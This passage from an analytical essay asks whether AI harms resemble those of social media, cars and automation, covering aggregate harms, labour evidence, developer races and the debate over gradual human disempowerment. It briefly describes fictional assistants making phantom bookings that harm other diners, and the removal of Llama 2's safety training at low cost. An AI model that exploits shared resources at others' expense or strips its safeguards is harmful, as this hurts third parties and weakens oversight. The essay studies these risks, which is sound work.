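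Lock-in may be stronger with AI assistants than on social media. An assistant that has learned about someone's work, family and habits would be as hard to replace as a good secretary, and some users treat a chatbot as a friend or therapist. The comparison with social media is weaker for virality, because a chatbot's answer normally goes to one person, although people also use chatbots to write posts that spread.

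The businesses also make money differently. A platform can show more ads when someone spends an extra hour in its feed, whereas an extra hour of chat on a flat monthly subscription adds to the developer's computing costs and brings in no direct revenue. The developer still has a reason to please customers, because it wants them to renew, but less reason to prolong their conversations. This difference will shrink if AI companies come to depend on advertising.

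The history of social media can also support an argument for more work on the product. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, argues that building safety in from the start is far cheaper and more effective than adding it later. Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok, recalls that platforms maximised engagement without asking experts how feeds might affect radicalisation or teenagers. Platforms also took years to set up a shared database for identifying terrorist material.

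She gives no measurements of what late repairs cost, so this is mainly the judgement of an experienced practitioner. Several of her recommendations also go beyond the product. She wants companies to put child development experts on their teams, publish test failures and pay people from affected groups to help with design, so her "safety by design" is closer to system safety than to a better test set.

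### When everyone's assistant does the same thing

Trivedi and colleagues describe how AI products could cause harm without ads or a monopoly. In their imagined San Francisco of 2027, three AI reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to guarantee their own users a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though each system has pursued its objective flawlessly.

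A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose 99 parties want dinner in a town with 99 tables, and each party's assistant tries to hold three tables so that its user can choose later. The first 33 parties take all 99. The other 66 hear that the town is full and stay at home. At the last minute, the 33 parties release their 66 spare tables, which stay empty. This is a collective trap, like the commuter town, because if one company's assistant held only one table, its users would lose their choice while everyone else kept theirs.

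Trivedi and colleagues trace such failures to the way developers train and test AI. In the usual mathematics, the chance that an action a turns situation s into situation s′ is P(s′ | s, a), which doesn't depend on the system's policy π, or general way of behaving. Once many people use the system, others adapt to it, as when restaurants start overbooking, and the chance becomes P_π(s′ | s, a), which depends on the policy. A fixed test set can't reveal this change, because running a test doesn't cause others to adapt.

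The dinner is fictional, but some evidence supports the general idea. In simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), pricing algorithms that competed repeatedly learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. An inspector who looked at one of these algorithms might see only a program that was good at earning money.

A product can also change what a test measured, even with a single user. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. Developers may check before launch that no single answer can do much harm, but an answer can do more harm as the user comes to trust the system. This is a good reason for longer tests. A trial that followed users for a year could find this problem, whereas no trial of one assistant would have found the empty restaurants.

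### Speed and early evidence on jobs

The number of cars in the United States grew from about 8,000 in 1900 to 23 million in 1930. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, as Vykhrest notes. In September 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, about one person in seven. Adoption this fast leaves researchers little time to find a harm before most people are exposed to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures exaggerate how fast AI changes society, because opening an app is easier than reorganising work around it. They cite an August 2024 study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs.

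That study is now old, and use has grown a great deal since. The distinction is still useful because it suggests that different harms will arrive at different speeds. Emotional dependence on a chatbot requires only a phone, so it could spread as fast as the app, while large job losses should take longer because companies would have to reorganise first.

Evidence on jobs is mixed so far. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who study American payroll records, reported in August 2026 that they had found no widespread displacement. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Beginners would probably suffer first if companies gave AI the simple tasks they used to give new staff.

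Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found that AI had almost no average effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Their data ended in 2024, before companies had AI that could carry out long tasks without help. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect gradual change, accept that copywriters and translators have already lost a substantial amount of work.

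These findings can all be true. If young workers in exposed jobs were 2% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them would be less than 0.4% of all jobs, which could easily go unnoticed in national totals. Studies of robots also find clear losses for some groups and a small average effect.

The cause is less certain, because higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring would also have hurt beginners. If AI did cause the whole gap, developers could not have discovered this by testing their models' answers, and more accurate answers might have widened it.

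### Competition between developers

Carmakers did not fit catalytic converters until all of them had to, and AI developers have faced a similar problem with slowing down. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to adopting without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, while Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

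This is good evidence that competition makes it hard to keep a promise to stop, but weaker evidence about ordinary product safety, which customers often want and will sometimes pay for.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard races to cut corners as an old problem with a known solution. American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and early airlines all went through such races until regulation made companies bear the costs of poor safety. With self-driving cars, caution has even helped companies succeed. Waymo is both the safest and the most successful, whereas Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

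But Narayanan and Kapoor point to social media as a case that went differently. People can usually see whose car crashed, and its maker's reputation suffers at once, but researchers can't agree on whether a feed is responsible when a teenager becomes depressed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Aggregate harms, such as traffic jams or a weak job market, will mostly resemble those of social media because no one company's product causes them, so companies' concern for their reputations will do little to prevent them.

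### What an AI developer can do that a carmaker could not

General Motors couldn't redesign the cars it had already sold. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. This is a large advantage over cars and robots, but not over feeds. Facebook could also change a ranking weight for everyone, but it often had little reason to.

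Because there are few AI companies, each might have enough users to give it a reason to restrict uses that benefit one user at others' expense. Suppose each spare restaurant booking is worth $5 to the party that makes it but costs other diners a total of $20. If a company serves 10% of all diners, only $2 of that cost falls on its own users, so allowing spare bookings looks like good service. If it serves 60%, its users bear $12 of the cost, and it would serve them better by banning the practice. Above a market share of 25%, the cost to its users exceeds the $5 benefit.

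That calculation has two weaknesses. It assumes users will stay with a company that denies them something useful. General Motors sold about half of all new American cars in the early 1960s, yet it had little reason to ease its customers' traffic by making smaller cars, because each buyer could have gone to Ford for a bigger one. The calculation also ignores people who are not customers, such as restaurant owners or a translator whose clients now use the product. In any case, Schneier and Sanders see monopoly as part of the danger and want stronger antitrust enforcement.

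AI also differs from every precedent in that the product can reason about its total effects. An assistant asked to hold three restaurant tables could work out what would happen if every assistant did the same, and decline. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for roughly this kind of reasoning.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that greater intelligence solves the problem and think it may make the problem worse. A more capable system is better at finding and exploiting opportunities, so it can destabilise existing arrangements faster. An assistant's refusal to hold spare restaurant tables also helps only if its users don't switch to a less scrupulous assistant.

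Open-weight models weaken the advantages of central control and of having only a few suppliers. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model. The developer can't withdraw a bad version from people who have already downloaded it or make them keep its safeguards. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish (2023) removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 with one graphics processor and less than $200.

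Open-weight models also have benefits relevant to aggregate harm. They reduce lock-in by giving users an alternative. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making powerful AI widely available because they worry about the concentration of power. Being able to correct every copy of a model at once is valuable only if one trusts the company or government that can do it.

### Gradual disempowerment

How far the precedents apply depends partly on what AI becomes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think it could produce a much worse version of the same kind of harm. In *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people could permanently lose influence over society even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

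Their argument starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to keep people reasonably content. As AI becomes able to compete with people in one role after another, that dependence weakens, and so do formal controls such as voting and consumer choice. A company or country that keeps people in these roles for their own sake risks losing to one that doesn't. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep it in others. People without economic power, for example, find it harder to influence their government.

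This could begin well before AI can replace whole teams. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but reflect human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people care about.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that, because no single agent causes a gradual loss of control, much of the work of managing it has to happen downstream of the AI itself, in how society integrates AI and makes sure that people's needs are met.

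Tom Davidson, who studies how a small group could use AI to seize power, disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever is left. He accepts that most people could lose power this way, but to a small human elite. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power too, unless their AI was misaligned. These people could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and they are few enough to reach an agreement.

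Davidson considers a scenario in which everyone loses power even though the technical alignment problem has been solved. He guesses that it is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He finds it most plausible if there are about twenty leading developers, hundreds of companies that adapt the developers' models, and customers who prefer AI that plays down what they are losing.

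Defenders of the original argument answer that property and taxes depend on a state to enforce them. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, a pensioner who loses his pension may be unable to earn a living. The defenders also doubt that the people formally in charge would stay in charge, since British officials collect taxes in the king's name without taking his orders. The dispute makes less difference for most people than it seems to, because they would lose their influence either way.

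Davidson also suggests that much of the work on this problem can wait, because gradual change gives people time to understand it and respond. The history of the car weighs against this, because sprawl was gradual and plainly visible, but cities had already built their roads and houses around cars by the time most planners regarded it as a problem. The response to CFCs is more encouraging, since governments agreed on a treaty within about two years of learning about the ozone hole.

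In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. In the scenarios he examines, every feedback loop makes the danger worse, and people watch passively as they lose control. He thinks history makes this implausible, and cites the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811–1812 and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He also expects different countries to take different paths. He uses the term "social singularity" for the possibility that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists.

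His objection is fair, although resistance does not always succeed. As Jedlička acknowledges, the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The people of Cincinnati who wanted speed limiters on cars lost their vote, but opponents of freeways in San Francisco stopped several. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 ended with a contract that limits how studios can use AI to write scripts, which did not require changing any AI model.

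### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so the effects could still be enormous. They think these effects will take decades, and that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. Factory work changed in a similar way when machines took over much of the manual labor. They expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, but they also want regulation to help.

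"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, systemic risks become "far more important" than catastrophic ones such as a rogue superintelligence. The systemic risks it lists include large job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, the decline of the free press and mass surveillance. It treats these as extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Its general remedy is resilience, which includes spreading power and resources widely so that society can cope with surprises.

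*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says the core of the thesis is "a very weak claim" about how technology and society affect each other. It doesn't depend on any specific forecast. That makes the thesis easier to accept, but it also means the claim can't rule out gradual disempowerment. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oviliahelens argues that even if AI's effects arrive slowly at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

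The precedents fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast better than Kulveit and colleagues'. Feeds, cars and robots hurt many people, but none made people in general unnecessary, and new kinds of work appeared after earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do the new work as well. If they are right, the danger is greater than the precedents suggest. But an argument based on AI's similarity to earlier technologies can't show that AI will differ from them in this way.

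### Not enough, or not important?

People draw two conclusions from the precedents that are easy to confuse. The weak conclusion is that product-level safety engineering is not enough. The strong one is that it matters little. A simple formula separates them. Let total harm be

H = n × h(q) + g(n, s),

where n is the amount of use, h is the average harm that each use does by itself, and q is the quality of the product. The last term, g, is the harm that comes from scale and incentives. It depends on the amount of use and on s, the laws, prices and institutions around the product.

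Even if a product were perfect and h were zero, g would remain. The weak conclusion therefore requires only that g be substantial for AI. AI's similarities to feeds and robots make this plausible, and it would be true in both the future Narayanan and Kapoor describe and the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The strong conclusion requires g to be much larger than n × h(q), and nobody has measured either quantity for AI. Even if g were very large, we would not know where to spend the next million dollars, because that depends on how much harm the money would prevent. American car safety standards saved hundreds of thousands of lives and were worth the money, even though they did nothing about sprawl.

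The formula is too simple in one respect, because the product can also affect g. A developer might reduce g by training assistants not to hold spare tables, or increase it by making a product so good that far more people use it, as safer cars could lead people in the commuter town to drive instead of taking the bus.

The precedents give no reason to do less about malfunction or misuse, because they were selected as cases in which the product neither malfunctioned nor was misused. Judging product safety from them alone is like judging seat belts only by the drivers who died wearing them, which leaves out everyone seat belts saved. An AI system that miscalculates a patient's dose or helps a novice make a pathogen still needs better engineering, even though other technologies caused harm while working as designed.
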